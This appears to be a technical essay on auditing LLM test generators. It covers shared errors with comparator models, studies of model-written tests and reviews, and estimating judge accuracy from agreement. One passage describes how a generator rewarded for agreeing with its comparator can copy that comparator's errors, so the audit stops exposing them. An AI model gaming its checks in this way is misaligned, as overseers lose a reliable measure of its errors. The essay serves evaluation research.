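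Developers can measure the overlap directly before they rely on a comparator. They take a sample of cases with trusted answers, find the ones the current generator gets wrong, and count how many of those errors the comparator repeats. With 100 errors and an overlap of 40%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points if the cases are independent. A generator with a 10% error rate would need about 1,000 checked cases to produce 100 errors. The sample should include many hard inputs, because easy ones would contain few of the errors that models tend to share. Developers also have to repeat the measurement during training, because the generator's errors change and the overlap may be quite different a few thousand steps later.

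## Do different models' tests miss the same bugs?

Two test suites miss the same bug if both accept the same wrong program. In the leap-year task, a suite without a century year accepts the program that checks only for divisibility by 4, because the suite lacks an input that exposes the bug. A suite that tests 1900 but expects True also accepts that program, because the expected output is wrong. Joint failures of programs show how often models work out the same wrong output, but not whether different models also overlook the same inputs.

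### Human bugs and model bugs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, studied LiveCodeBench, a public collection of contest problems. Its tests use inputs from a language model and expected outputs from a trusted solution. The researchers submitted model-written solutions that had passed these tests to LeetCode, a programming website with its own private tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

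Test suites built from model output also missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. The models' mistakes formed tight clusters, while human mistakes varied widely, and Ma and colleagues conclude that tests from models concentrate on the mistakes models make. Slow programs may explain part of the gap, because the human submissions in Ma and colleagues' own benchmark include programs that failed only by running out of time, and a test usually needs a large input to expose those.

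Catching bugs in model-written code matters most for a generator in training, because the coder is a model. But if models wrote every wrong program in an audit's fixed pool, two generators may score the same because both catch the typical model mistakes. Adding incorrect human submissions to the pool increases the chance of detecting a difference between them.

Ma and colleagues' benchmark, TCGBench, has 1,840 recent contest problems with an average of about 37 wrong human submissions each. They measured detection rate, the share of wrong programs the tests catch, and verifier accuracy, the share of problems on which the tests catch every known wrong program. Three open models wrote 50 tests per problem, including the expected outputs, but few of the tests agreed with the trusted solution. The resulting detection rates were often below 60%, and verifier accuracy was below 10%. On problems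 with official tests, the models' programs did substantially better on the models' own tests than on the official ones.

Using the trusted solution for the expected outputs helped, but adding more tests had a diminishing effect. With random inputs, 100 tests per problem caught 82.85% of the wrong programs on one of the three contest sites. Ma and colleagues explain the plateau by the correlation between tests. If p is the average chance that one test catches a wrong program and r is the correlation between tests, the detection rate approaches roughly

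1 − (1 − p)^(1/r).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the limit is 89%, no matter how many tests the generator writes. This is a rough approximation, because it uses the formula for the effective number of comparators, which applies only to averages.

Mixing inputs from two models raised verifier accuracy in a study by Ma and colleagues on problems from Codeforces, another of the contest sites. Averaged over suites of up to 50 tests, accuracy was 0.201 with inputs from DeepSeek-V3, 0.169 with inputs from Qwen2.5-72B and 0.263 with a mix of both. A trusted solution supplied all the expected outputs, so the gain must come from the inputs. The two models' inputs therefore missed partly different bugs, which is what a developer hopes for in a second model chosen as a comparator.

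Showing the model wrong human submissions helped even more. SAGA, a method by Ma and colleagues, gives a model correct and wrong human submissions and asks it for inputs that would tell them apart. On 270 newer problems, with 50 tests each, SAGA had a detection rate of 90.62% and a verifier accuracy of 32.58%, compared with 81.07% and 16.72% for random inputs. In a separate experiment on Codeforces problems, Ma and colleagues removed the wrong submissions from the prompts and doubled the number of correct ones, and verifier accuracy fell from 47.08% to 38.73%. If some of the submissions that guided the tests were also used for scoring, part of SAGA's advantage comes from that overlap.

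### Cases that all four models tend to leave out

Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *CodeHacker*, studied which behaviours model-written tests leave unchecked in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. They had four models (GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini-3.6-flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B) write tests for 895 complex Java functions. Each model worked in four ways: from a plain prompt, with a plan written first, with feedback about planted faults that its first tests had missed, and through Panta, a tool that repeats generation and repair. This gave 14,320 sets of tests, and the main analysis used the 72.1% that ran successfully.

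The researchers listed the cases that each function's tests should cover. For inputs, they counted how often a test supplied the relevant value. For branches, they changed one branch at a time and counted how often a test's assertion detected the change.

| Case | Share that the tests covered |
|---|---|
| True or False as an input | over 93% |
| Empty list or string as an input | 38.8% |
| Null (no value) as an input | 34.8% |
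| Negative number as an input | 23.8% |
| Default branch, for values that no listed case matches | 31.2% |
| Catch block, which handles an error | 10.0% |

Nearly every combination of model and prompt scored low on negative, null and empty inputs. Better prompts helped with some of these inputs. GPT-5.4 supplied null in 33% of the relevant cases with a plain prompt and in 69% with feedback on planted faults. Catch blocks were harder, and GPT-5.4 scored only 18% on them even with Panta.

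When coverage is this low, much of what the models miss must overlap, though these percentages don't show whether they skip the same functions. If two suites each check 10% of the catch blocks, at least 80% remain unchecked by either. Four such suites would leave 60% unchecked even if no two checked the same block. If two suites each cover 34.8% of the null-input cases, at least 30% of the cases are missed by both, or about 43% if their misses are independent.

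A test suite can have full branch coverage and still have these gaps. Suppose a function has the condition "the text is null or the text is empty". An empty text makes the condition true and an ordinary text makes it false, so testing just those two gives full branch coverage without testing null. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) illustrates the problem on 29 real Python bugs. Human and model tests had almost the same line coverage, but the model's tests were unlikely to target the faulty code unless the prompt gave information about the bug.

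Mutation scores can also hide gaps, because they count only the faults that the tool plants. Shi and colleagues used PIT, the classical Java tool, with settings that produced a mutant for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. A test suite could ignore almost all of those statements and its score would barely drop. For catch blocks, PIT's mutants gave a score of 44.5%, while the researchers' stricter method gave 10.0%. PIT had mutants for fewer than half of these blocks, and those may have been the easier ones to test.

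Developers who compare two generators should count the tests for specific kinds of input, such as empty lists and negative numbers, as well as comparing overall scores. A classical tool such as a fuzzer can supply many of the inputs that both generators miss, without depending on a model's biases.

Some of the gaps may be smaller than they look. The analysis could not determine the value of 29.3% of the test inputs, so the tests may cover more cases than it reported. It also counted a missing null test as a gap for every parameter that can hold null, even if the function doesn't promise to handle null. A contest problem may forbid null inputs. The models were also given each function's source code, whereas a test generator may get only the task description.

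### Tests written after faulty code

Seeing the code can also make the expected outputs in a model's tests worse. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect in Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers kept programs that ran but returned a wrong output, and dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task they then chose the program that failed the fewest tests, to get hard-to-find faults.

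The same model then wrote tests for its faulty program. In one arrangement, it started a new conversation with only the task description. In another, it also got the faulty code. In a third, it wrote the tests in the same conversation as the code, as might happen when a developer uses a coding assistant. A test detected the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed it.

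Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, while tests written after the code in the same conversation detected about 14%. The gap appeared in all five models:

| Model | Loss when the prompt includes the faulty code | Loss when the code comes earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 points | 10.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 points | 13.8 points |
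| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 points | 17.7 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.7 points | 7.9 points |

All ten differences were statistically significant. When the prompt contained the code, removing the description lowered detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the change wasn't significant for any model.

Tests written from the description often had inputs that were less likely to make the faulty program and the reference solution return different outputs than the inputs of tests written with the code. They still detected more faults, probably because their expected outputs were better. The number of tests doesn't explain the advantage, because asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to verify its own work almost doubled the number of tests but still did worse than the description-only prompt. Line coverage doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5-mini's tests covered 96.6%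 of lines with the description alone and 95.2% with the code in the same conversation.

Asking the model to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check its tests afterwards did not remove the loss. Making the descriptions vaguer didn't reverse the result either. On the MBPP benchmark, tests written from three kinds of weakened description still had a fault detection rate 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than tests written from the original description plus the code.

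*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes one case of the same mechanism. A model given a correct function wrote a test expecting True, while a model given a faulty version treated the fault as intended behavior and expected False.

Writing tests from the description doesn't make them independent of the model's code. The same model wrote both, and its tests still missed about three-quarters of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately selected difficult ones. No model tested another model's code, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different model would be less influenced by a faulty program.

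### What a comparator should be allowed to see

These results suggest that in audits, a comparator that predicts expected outputs should get the task description and the bare inputs in a new conversation, without the program or the tests it is checking. If the prompt includes the generator's test for 1900 with the expected output True, the comparator may agree only because it saw that answer.

The evidence for the rule is stronger for programs than for tests. Konstantinou and colleagues showed models faulty code, but no experiment here measured the effect of showing a comparator another generator's tests. Such an effect is likely, because the mistake is more explicit in a test's wrong expected output than in the code.

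An audit can safely show a comparator the program if the comparator only chooses inputs and the expected outputs come from a source that hasn't seen the program. Seeing the program may help the comparator find inputs that expose the fault, since tests written with the code often reached it more frequently. Xu and colleagues' second training stage and Code-A1 both show the generator a program to break, and both use a reference solution to check or correct the expected outputs.

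### Does a second model find more errors?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests whether a reviewer from another company finds errors that the original model misses. Song used 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and planted five errors in each, 150 in all. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They read the texts and listed the problems they found, without writing or running tests.

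In the main comparison, every pair of reviews used the same prompt, which contained only the text. An error counted as found if either review in the pair found it.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 | 42.7% |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 56.7% |
| Two by GPT-5.4, on 29 of the texts | 76 of 145 | 52.4% |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4, on the same 29 texts | 82 of 145 | 56.6% |

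The 14-point difference between the first two rows was significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points), but the 4.1-point difference between the last two was not (−2.1 to 10.3). The second result does not show whether mixing the models helped or GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer of these texts. A single GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, and a single Claude review found 56.

Song's experiment can't separate the two explanations because Claude wrote every text. A better test would have Claude and GPT-5.4 each write half of the texts and review all of them. If each model found more errors in the other's texts, independence would be the likely cause. If GPT-5.4 found more errors in both halves, ability would explain most of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest reviewer, scored no higher than a Claude review in a new session, which suggests that ability matters.

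Claude and GPT-5.4 missed more of the same errors than they would have if their reviews were independent. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so by chance they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they missed 65. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%, or two more errors.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Song's study is a single-author preprint. Its same-model reviews come partly from his earlier preprints, and no raw model output survives for those reviews. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so he couldn't confirm that they came from a model. He describes the remaining same-model records as unverified. The main result comes from the first of three runs. Across the runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and the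 pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

The scoring could also have favoured GPT-5.4. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean text, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would exaggerate the 14-point difference. It could also credit a finding that named the right line number but described a different problem, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Song repeated the comparison on public data from another benchmark, with a different task and different models, and found no clear effect. Mixing models raised the share of errors found by 0.5 points (interval −1.2 to 2.2).

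### What ties a comparator to the generator

A comparator may share several things with the generator, and the evidence that each one matters varies greatly in strength. None of it comes from directly comparing tests written by two trained generators.

| What they share | Closest evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Base model | In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, voting helped less among programs from one model than among programs from different models. In Song's reviews, findings overlapped by 52% to 62% within one model and by 37% to 46% between Claude and other models. |
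| Training data | No experiment isolates it. Models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often, but they may also share an architecture and training methods. |
| Prompt | The effect appears small. In the same experiment, varying the prompt improved voting less than varying the model did. |
| Sight of the program | Detection fell from about 25% to 14% in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. |
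| Reference solutions | No experiment measured it. |
| Distillation, or training one model on another's output | No experiment measured whether the two models then miss the same bugs. |

Song measures the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors that both found, divided by the number that at least one found. He also compared changing the prompt with changing the model in a small security audit of two software libraries. Three models each reviewed the code from the viewpoint of an attacker, a defender and a designer. Findings overlapped by 22.8% on average when only the viewpoint changed and by 15.2% when only the model changed. This difference is in the same direction as the result for programs, but nobody checked whether the findings were real defects.

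The missing evidence on reference solutions matters because generators with different base models can learn the same fault from a shared solution, and their agreement can then be mistaken for independent confirmation. Developers can check for shared solutions by comparing the problems and solutions used to train the two models, if they have access to them.

A comparator distilled from the generator may miss the same bugs, even when their base models differ. Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on SAGA's output for 15,000 problems. With 50 tests per problem, the small model had a detection rate of 89.44%, close to the 90.62% of SAGA with DeepSeek-V3. The small model learned its testing strategies from SAGA, so it would be a poor choice for checking them, although the similar totals don't show that the two systems miss the same bugs. A developer who chooses an open model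 as a comparator may not know which other models supplied its training data.

### When a comparator's answers enter training

A comparator that starts out independent can lose its independence through how developers use it, most directly when they reward the generator for agreeing with it. Suppose the current generator gets 100 of 1,000 expected outputs wrong and the comparator gets 80 wrong. Both are wrong on 40 of the same cases, and they give the same wrong output each time. They disagree on 100 cases, and the comparison exposes 60 of the generator's errors. If training rewards agreement until the generator copies the comparator on every case, the generator's errors fall from 100 to 80, but disagreements fall from 100 to zero, so the comparison exposes none of the remaining errors.

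Filtering the training data has a similar effect. If developers dropped the 100 cases on which the two disagree and trained on the other 900, all 40 shared errors would remain, making up 4.4% of what is left, and the generator would learn them again.

A comparator's tests can also influence the generator through the coder. If the coder trains on those tests, it learns to avoid the bugs they catch, and its remaining mistakes are mostly ones the comparator misses. When the generator trains on the coder's programs, it encounters fewer bugs that the comparator would have caught. If developers keep whichever checkpoint disagrees least with the comparator, they also favour checkpoints that share the comparator's errors, even if they never use the comparator in a reward.

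Adjudication avoids copying the comparator's errors, because only answers from a trusted source enter training. But the generator learns the correct answers to those inputs, so its later agreement on them is weak evidence about how it handles other inputs. As with the archives of old programs, an audit therefore needs a second set of tasks that training never uses.

No experiment here followed a test generator while its comparator's answers entered training. The nearest evidence comes from Chen and Pan's image models, where a judge that repeatedly learned from its own labels recovered less of its agreement with outside scorers each time. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) describes a related problem for coding models, a "verification ceiling" in which the quality and variety of model-written training data can't exceed what the verifier can recognise. When language models judged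 and selected solutions for training, different judges chose partly different sets. The choice of judge therefore affects what the trained model learns, which may include the judge's mistakes.

A second comparator that is not used in training can reveal this kind of influence. If the generator's disagreement with the first comparator falls much faster than its disagreement with the second, the generator may be learning to imitate the first.

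## Can error rates be worked out from agreement alone?

Some tasks have no trusted source for adjudication. There may be no reference solution, the inputs may be too large for a brute-force solver, and nobody may have time to work out the answers by hand. Developers then know only how often the generator and its comparators agree. Under strong assumptions, they can calculate each one's accuracy from those agreement rates.

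### Three judges and no answer key

Take a set of yes-or-no cases, such as "is 3 the correct output for this input?", and three judges that answer all of them. A judge can be a generator, a snapshot or any other model. Judge i is right with probability cᵢ, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the judges' errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

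aᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ + (1 − cᵢ)(1 − cⱼ).

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2cᵢ − 1)(2cⱼ − 1).

The quantity 2c − 1 is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations for three unknowns. Multiplying two of the equations and dividing by the third leaves one unknown:

(2c₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1).

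Suppose three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Judges 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of cases, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Someone who saw only these three rates could work out the accuracies. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first judge, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the first judge's accuracy is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the other two accuracies are 0.8 and 0.7.

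The square root could also be −0.8, which gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Three judges that are usually wrong produce the same agreement rates as three that are usually right. To choose between the two solutions, developers have to assume that most of the judges are better than chance.

Estimates from agreement alone are also less precise than estimates from trusted answers. With 1,000 cases, the standard error for the first judge is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if developers had trusted answers to every case.

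Most expected outputs are numbers or lists, not yes or no. If generators make errors independently and their wrong answers never match, two generators agree only when both are right. Their agreement rate is then the product of their accuracies, aᵢⱼ = cᵢcⱼ, and developers can solve for the accuracies in the same way.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

Now suppose the three judges are the current generator, its snapshot and an outside model, and each is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases. The outside model's errors are independent of the other two's, so it agrees with each of them on 68% of cases. The generator and the snapshot agree on 96%, because they are both right on 78% of cases and both wrong on 18%. The formula gives

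(2c₁ − 1)² = 0.92 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.92,

which puts the generator and the snapshot at about 98% and the outside model at about 69%. All three are in fact equally good.

The formula assumes that two judges can agree very often only by being very accurate. It therefore treats the 18% of cases that the related pair get wrong together as evidence that they are right. The outside model disagrees with them on most of those cases, so its estimated accuracy falls. The result is similar when there are many possible answers, with estimates of 98% for the related pair and 65% for the outside model. If training made the generator and snapshot agree on 99% of cases without changing their accuracy, their estimated accuracy would rise above 99%.

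Majority voting has the same fault. If developers score each judge by how often it agrees with the majority, the related pair score 98% and the outside model scores 70%, because two judges that agree outvote the third. Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem if they share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

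The formula can also overestimate accuracy when the models come from different companies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On one benchmark, their average accuracy was 92% and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Three judges with those average figures would agree with each other on about 93.5% of cases. The formula would then put each judge's accuracy at nearly 97%, underestimating their error rate by more than half.

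In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues used five open models, each with two kinds of prompt, as ten judges of 2,000 pairs of responses. They then reversed the reference labels on some of the pairs where the most biased judges had backed the response that the new label ranked lower, and left the votes unchanged. On the 969 pairs where at least three-quarters of the judges agreed, the majority matched the label 89.7% of the time with 5% of labels reversed, and 79.1% of the time with 20% reversed. The reversals are artificial, but a method that uses only the votes would estimate the same accuracies in both cases.

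### Estimates that allow for more kinds of error

The simple formula also requires each judge to be equally accurate on correct and incorrect programs, which test suites rarely are. Suppose 90% of the programs in a pool are wrong and three suites reject every program. Each suite is right about 90% of the programs, but because the suites always agree, the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, remove this requirement. They use balanced accuracy, π, the average of a judge's accuracy on the yes cases and on the no cases, which is 50% for a suite that rejects everything. Scoring a yes as +1 and a no as −1, they show that the covariance between two judges' answers is

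covᵢⱼ = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1),

where b is the share of yes cases minus the share of no cases. If the two shares are equal and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds, this becomes the earlier formula. With many judges, the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix all come from a single list of numbers, one per judge, which a spectral method (one based on the matrix's eigenvectors) recovers. They estimate b from the joint behaviour of judges in threes. The method assumes independent errors, at least three judges whose balanced accuracies differ from one another and from 50%, and a majority of judges better than chance.

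They tested the method on five real datasets, including one of 19,000 telescope recordings in which the task is to separate gamma rays from background. Ten classifiers were each trained on 200 examples. Weighting their answers by the estimated accuracies gave better predictions than majority voting, and predictions about 2% better than an earlier spectral method. This comparison tested only the combined predictions, which can be good even if the accuracy estimates are somewhat off. The classifiers also had separate training samples, which probably made their errors less alike than those of a generator and its snapshot.

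Four judges make it possible to check for shared errors. Let xᵢⱼ = 2aᵢⱼ − 1. If all errors are independent, x₁₂x₃₄, x₁₃x₂₄ and x₁₄x₂₃ are equal, since each is the product of all four judges' values of 2c − 1. If we add a second outside model to the example, also 80% accurate and independent, the first product is 0.92 × 0.36 = 0.33, while the other two are 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13, so some of the judges must share errors.

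The products don't show which judges share errors. The same six agreement rates would arise if the generator and its snapshot were independent and 98% accurate, while the two outside models were 69% accurate and shared errors with each other. Developers can settle this because they know the snapshot is an earlier copy of the generator. If they leave the snapshot out, the other three judges give the correct accuracy of 80%, provided the outside models are independent.

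*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) presents a method based on these differences between products. The method assumes that judges fall into groups and that each group gets its information about the truth from one hidden source, so judges in the same group can share errors while different groups are independent. The algorithm sorts the judges into groups using only their answers. It then estimates each source's answers and treats the sources as independent judges.

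They tried it on three datasets from a competition to detect cancer mutations, with more than 100,000 cases each. The average of the two error rates was:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Method that assumes independence | Method that finds groups | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Finding the groups helped on all three, although on S2 one of the classifiers did better alone. These figures also measure combined predictions. In a simulation with 20 classifiers and one correlated group, the method nearly matched the best possible result with up to six members in the group, but did worse as the group grew to ten. An audit with one outside model and a dozen snapshots would be much harder.

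### What logic can rule out

Some wrong answers break a rule that every correct set of answers must follow. Suppose a task asks for the length of the shortest route between two towns. Adding a road to the map can't make that route longer, so if the generator's expected output increases after a road is added, at least one of its two expected outputs is wrong, whatever the true lengths are.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with logical rules about their answers. The classifiers decide whether a noun phrase names a city, an animal and so on. Nothing is both a city and an animal, and every bird is an animal, so when answers break these rules, at least one of them is wrong. The method searches for the error rates and true answers that best fit both the classifiers' answers and the rules. It assumes that most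 classifiers are better than chance.

With six classifiers and about 554,000 noun phrases, the gap between estimated and true error rates was 0.152 on a set of seven categories and 0.180 on a set of eleven. For majority voting, the gaps were 0.238 and 0.303. The paper calls the gap a mean but defines it as a sum over the classifiers, and its corresponding figures for rankings are too large to be means of six. If the gaps are sums, the estimates were off by about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per classifier, which fits the paper's claim of "within a few percent". Majority voting was off by about 4 and 5.

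Rules can expose shared errors because a generator and its snapshot can agree perfectly and still break a rule. But a rule catches only the errors that violate it. For example, two generators that both count every road as one kilometre too long could satisfy the rule about added roads on every map. For errors that break no rule, the method still relies on agreement and would probably overrate a related pair.

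*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) looks for signs that the assumptions have failed. It notes that majority voting always returns plausible accuracies, even when they are badly wrong, while the equations for three independent judges can return impossible ones. Suppose the outside model agreed with the generator on 70% of cases and with the snapshot on 66%, while the generator and snapshot still agreed on 96%. The formula would put the generator's accuracy at 104%, so its assumptions must be false.

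However, a possible result isn't necessarily correct, and the 98% in the example would raise no suspicion. Corrada-Emmanuel tested sets of three classifiers on three datasets and rejected those that gave impossible results. The estimates from the remaining sets were sometimes within 1% of the true values, but he reports that even small correlations remained a problem.

Corrada-Emmanuel's later paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), works out which sets of accuracies are logically possible given the judges' answers, instead of estimating a single value. Its method raises an alarm if none of those sets meets a required standard. The generator and the outside model disagree on 32% of cases, so their error rates add up to at least 32%, and they can't both be more than 84% accurate. If developers require 85%, the alarm goes off, but it doesn't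 show which of the two is below the standard.

This reasoning assumes only that each case has one correct answer, so correlated errors can't cause a false alarm, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) emphasises in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. But correlated errors can prevent the alarm from going off when it should. The generator and its snapshot disagree on only 4% of cases, which is consistent with both being 98% accurate. If two judges always agree, the method can't rule out any level of accuracy.

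The published version uses even less information, only how often each judge gave each answer. Corrada-Emmanuel applied it to 25 comparisons of chatbot responses, where a judge could prefer response A, prefer response B or call a tie. The benchmark's authors chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, and GPT-4 chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. He reports that the alarm goes off whenever the judges are required to be more than 46% accurate on every type of answer.

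That figure seems too low. If the correct answers were A 6 times, B 15 times and a tie 4 times, both judges could be right on at least two-thirds of each type. No other answer key allows a higher minimum, so on these counts the alarm should go off only when the required accuracy is above two-thirds.

### Repairing the estimate with adjudicated cases

Shared errors add one term to the formula:

2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (2cᵢ − 1)(2cⱼ − 1) + 4γᵢⱼ,

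where γ is the share of cases that both judges get wrong, minus the share they would both get wrong if their errors were independent. For the generator and its snapshot, γ is 0.18 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14. Subtracting 4 × 0.14 from 0.92 leaves 0.36, and the formula then gives 80% for all three judges.

Developers can't calculate γ from agreement, but they can estimate it by adjudicating a random sample. With 100 cases, the repaired formula estimates the generator's error rate with a standard error of about 4 points. Simply counting the generator's errors in the same 100 cases gives about the same standard error and doesn't require an independent outside model.

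The unadjudicated cases are more useful for choosing what to check. Suppose developers have 10,000 cases and know that the generator agrees with the outside model on 68% of them. They adjudicate 50 of the agreements and 50 of the disagreements, each chosen at random, and find that the generator is right on 47 and 25 of them. Its estimated accuracy is

0.68 × 47/50 + 0.32 × 25/50 = 0.80.

The standard error is now 3.2 points. Without the outside model, developers would have to adjudicate 156 cases to reach the same precision. The outside model only sorts cases into two groups, so its errors can make the estimate less precise but can't bias it. Sorting by agreement with the snapshot gives a standard error of 3.95 points, which is barely an improvement, because 96% of the cases fall into one group.

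Another option is to let the outside model grade the generator, then correct the grade for that model's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. The outside model approves 80% of the generator's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so a generator with accuracy θ gets an average grade of 0.2 + 0.6θ. The generator's average grade is 68%, and solving for θ gives its correct accuracy of 80%.

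This works only if the two approval rates are right for the current generator. Kim and colleagues found that model judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they approve wrong answers they would also have given. They recommend calibrating each pair of model and judge on trusted answers. If the outside model approves half of the generator's wrong answers later in training, while the generator's accuracy stays at 80%, the grade rises to 74% and the old correction estimates the accuracy at 90%. Developers therefore need newly adjudicated cases from the current generator.

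### Dividing the budget

An audit can spend its time on setting up more comparators or on adjudicating more cases. Suppose it has 20 hours, adjudication takes five minutes a case, and setting up an outside comparator takes four hours, the same as 48 cases. Each comparator is 80% accurate on yes-or-no cases. Developers group the cases by how many comparators agree with the generator and divide the adjudication among the groups as efficiently as possible. The approximate standard errors of the generator's accuracy are:

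| Outside comparators | Cases adjudicated | If the comparators' errors are independent | If the comparators are copies of one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| 1 | 192 | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 144 | 2.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 3 | 96 | 2.1 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 48 | 2.4 points | 4.6 points |

The first outside comparator is worth adding in either case. A second is worth adding only if it reduces the standard error by more than about 13% for the same number of adjudicated cases, which developers can check on cases they have already adjudicated. Developers with no comparators and no adjudicated cases could sensibly start by adjudicating a random batch of perhaps 100 cases and adding one outside model. After that, adjudicating more cases is the safer choice unless a second comparator turns out to differ from the first.

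In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, adding a second copy of a judge trained from a different random seed raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier models raised that number from 1.88 to 3.83.

However, a weak comparator may do a poor job of separating the generator's right answers from its wrong ones, even if its errors are independent. For the 80% accurate generator, an independent comparator that is right 65% of the time reduces the standard error by only about 5%. One that is right 90% of the time reduces it by about 25%, even if it repeats 40% of the generator's errors. Developers should therefore choose comparators by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, which depends on both accuracy and independence.

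Hossain and colleagues could estimate shared errors for their filtering methods from about 100 trusted labels. But their main judges were wrong on more than a third of cases, so auditing a more accurate generator would take more labels.

Part of the adjudication budget should go to disagreements between the generator and its snapshot, which are enough to measure the change in the error rate. An audit repeated at 20 checkpoints can also justify more comparators, because it sets up each one once but adjudicates new cases every time. Spread over the 20 checkpoints, the four hours of setup take as long as adjudicating 2.4 cases at each, and a second comparator is worth adding if it reduces the standard error by as little as 1%.
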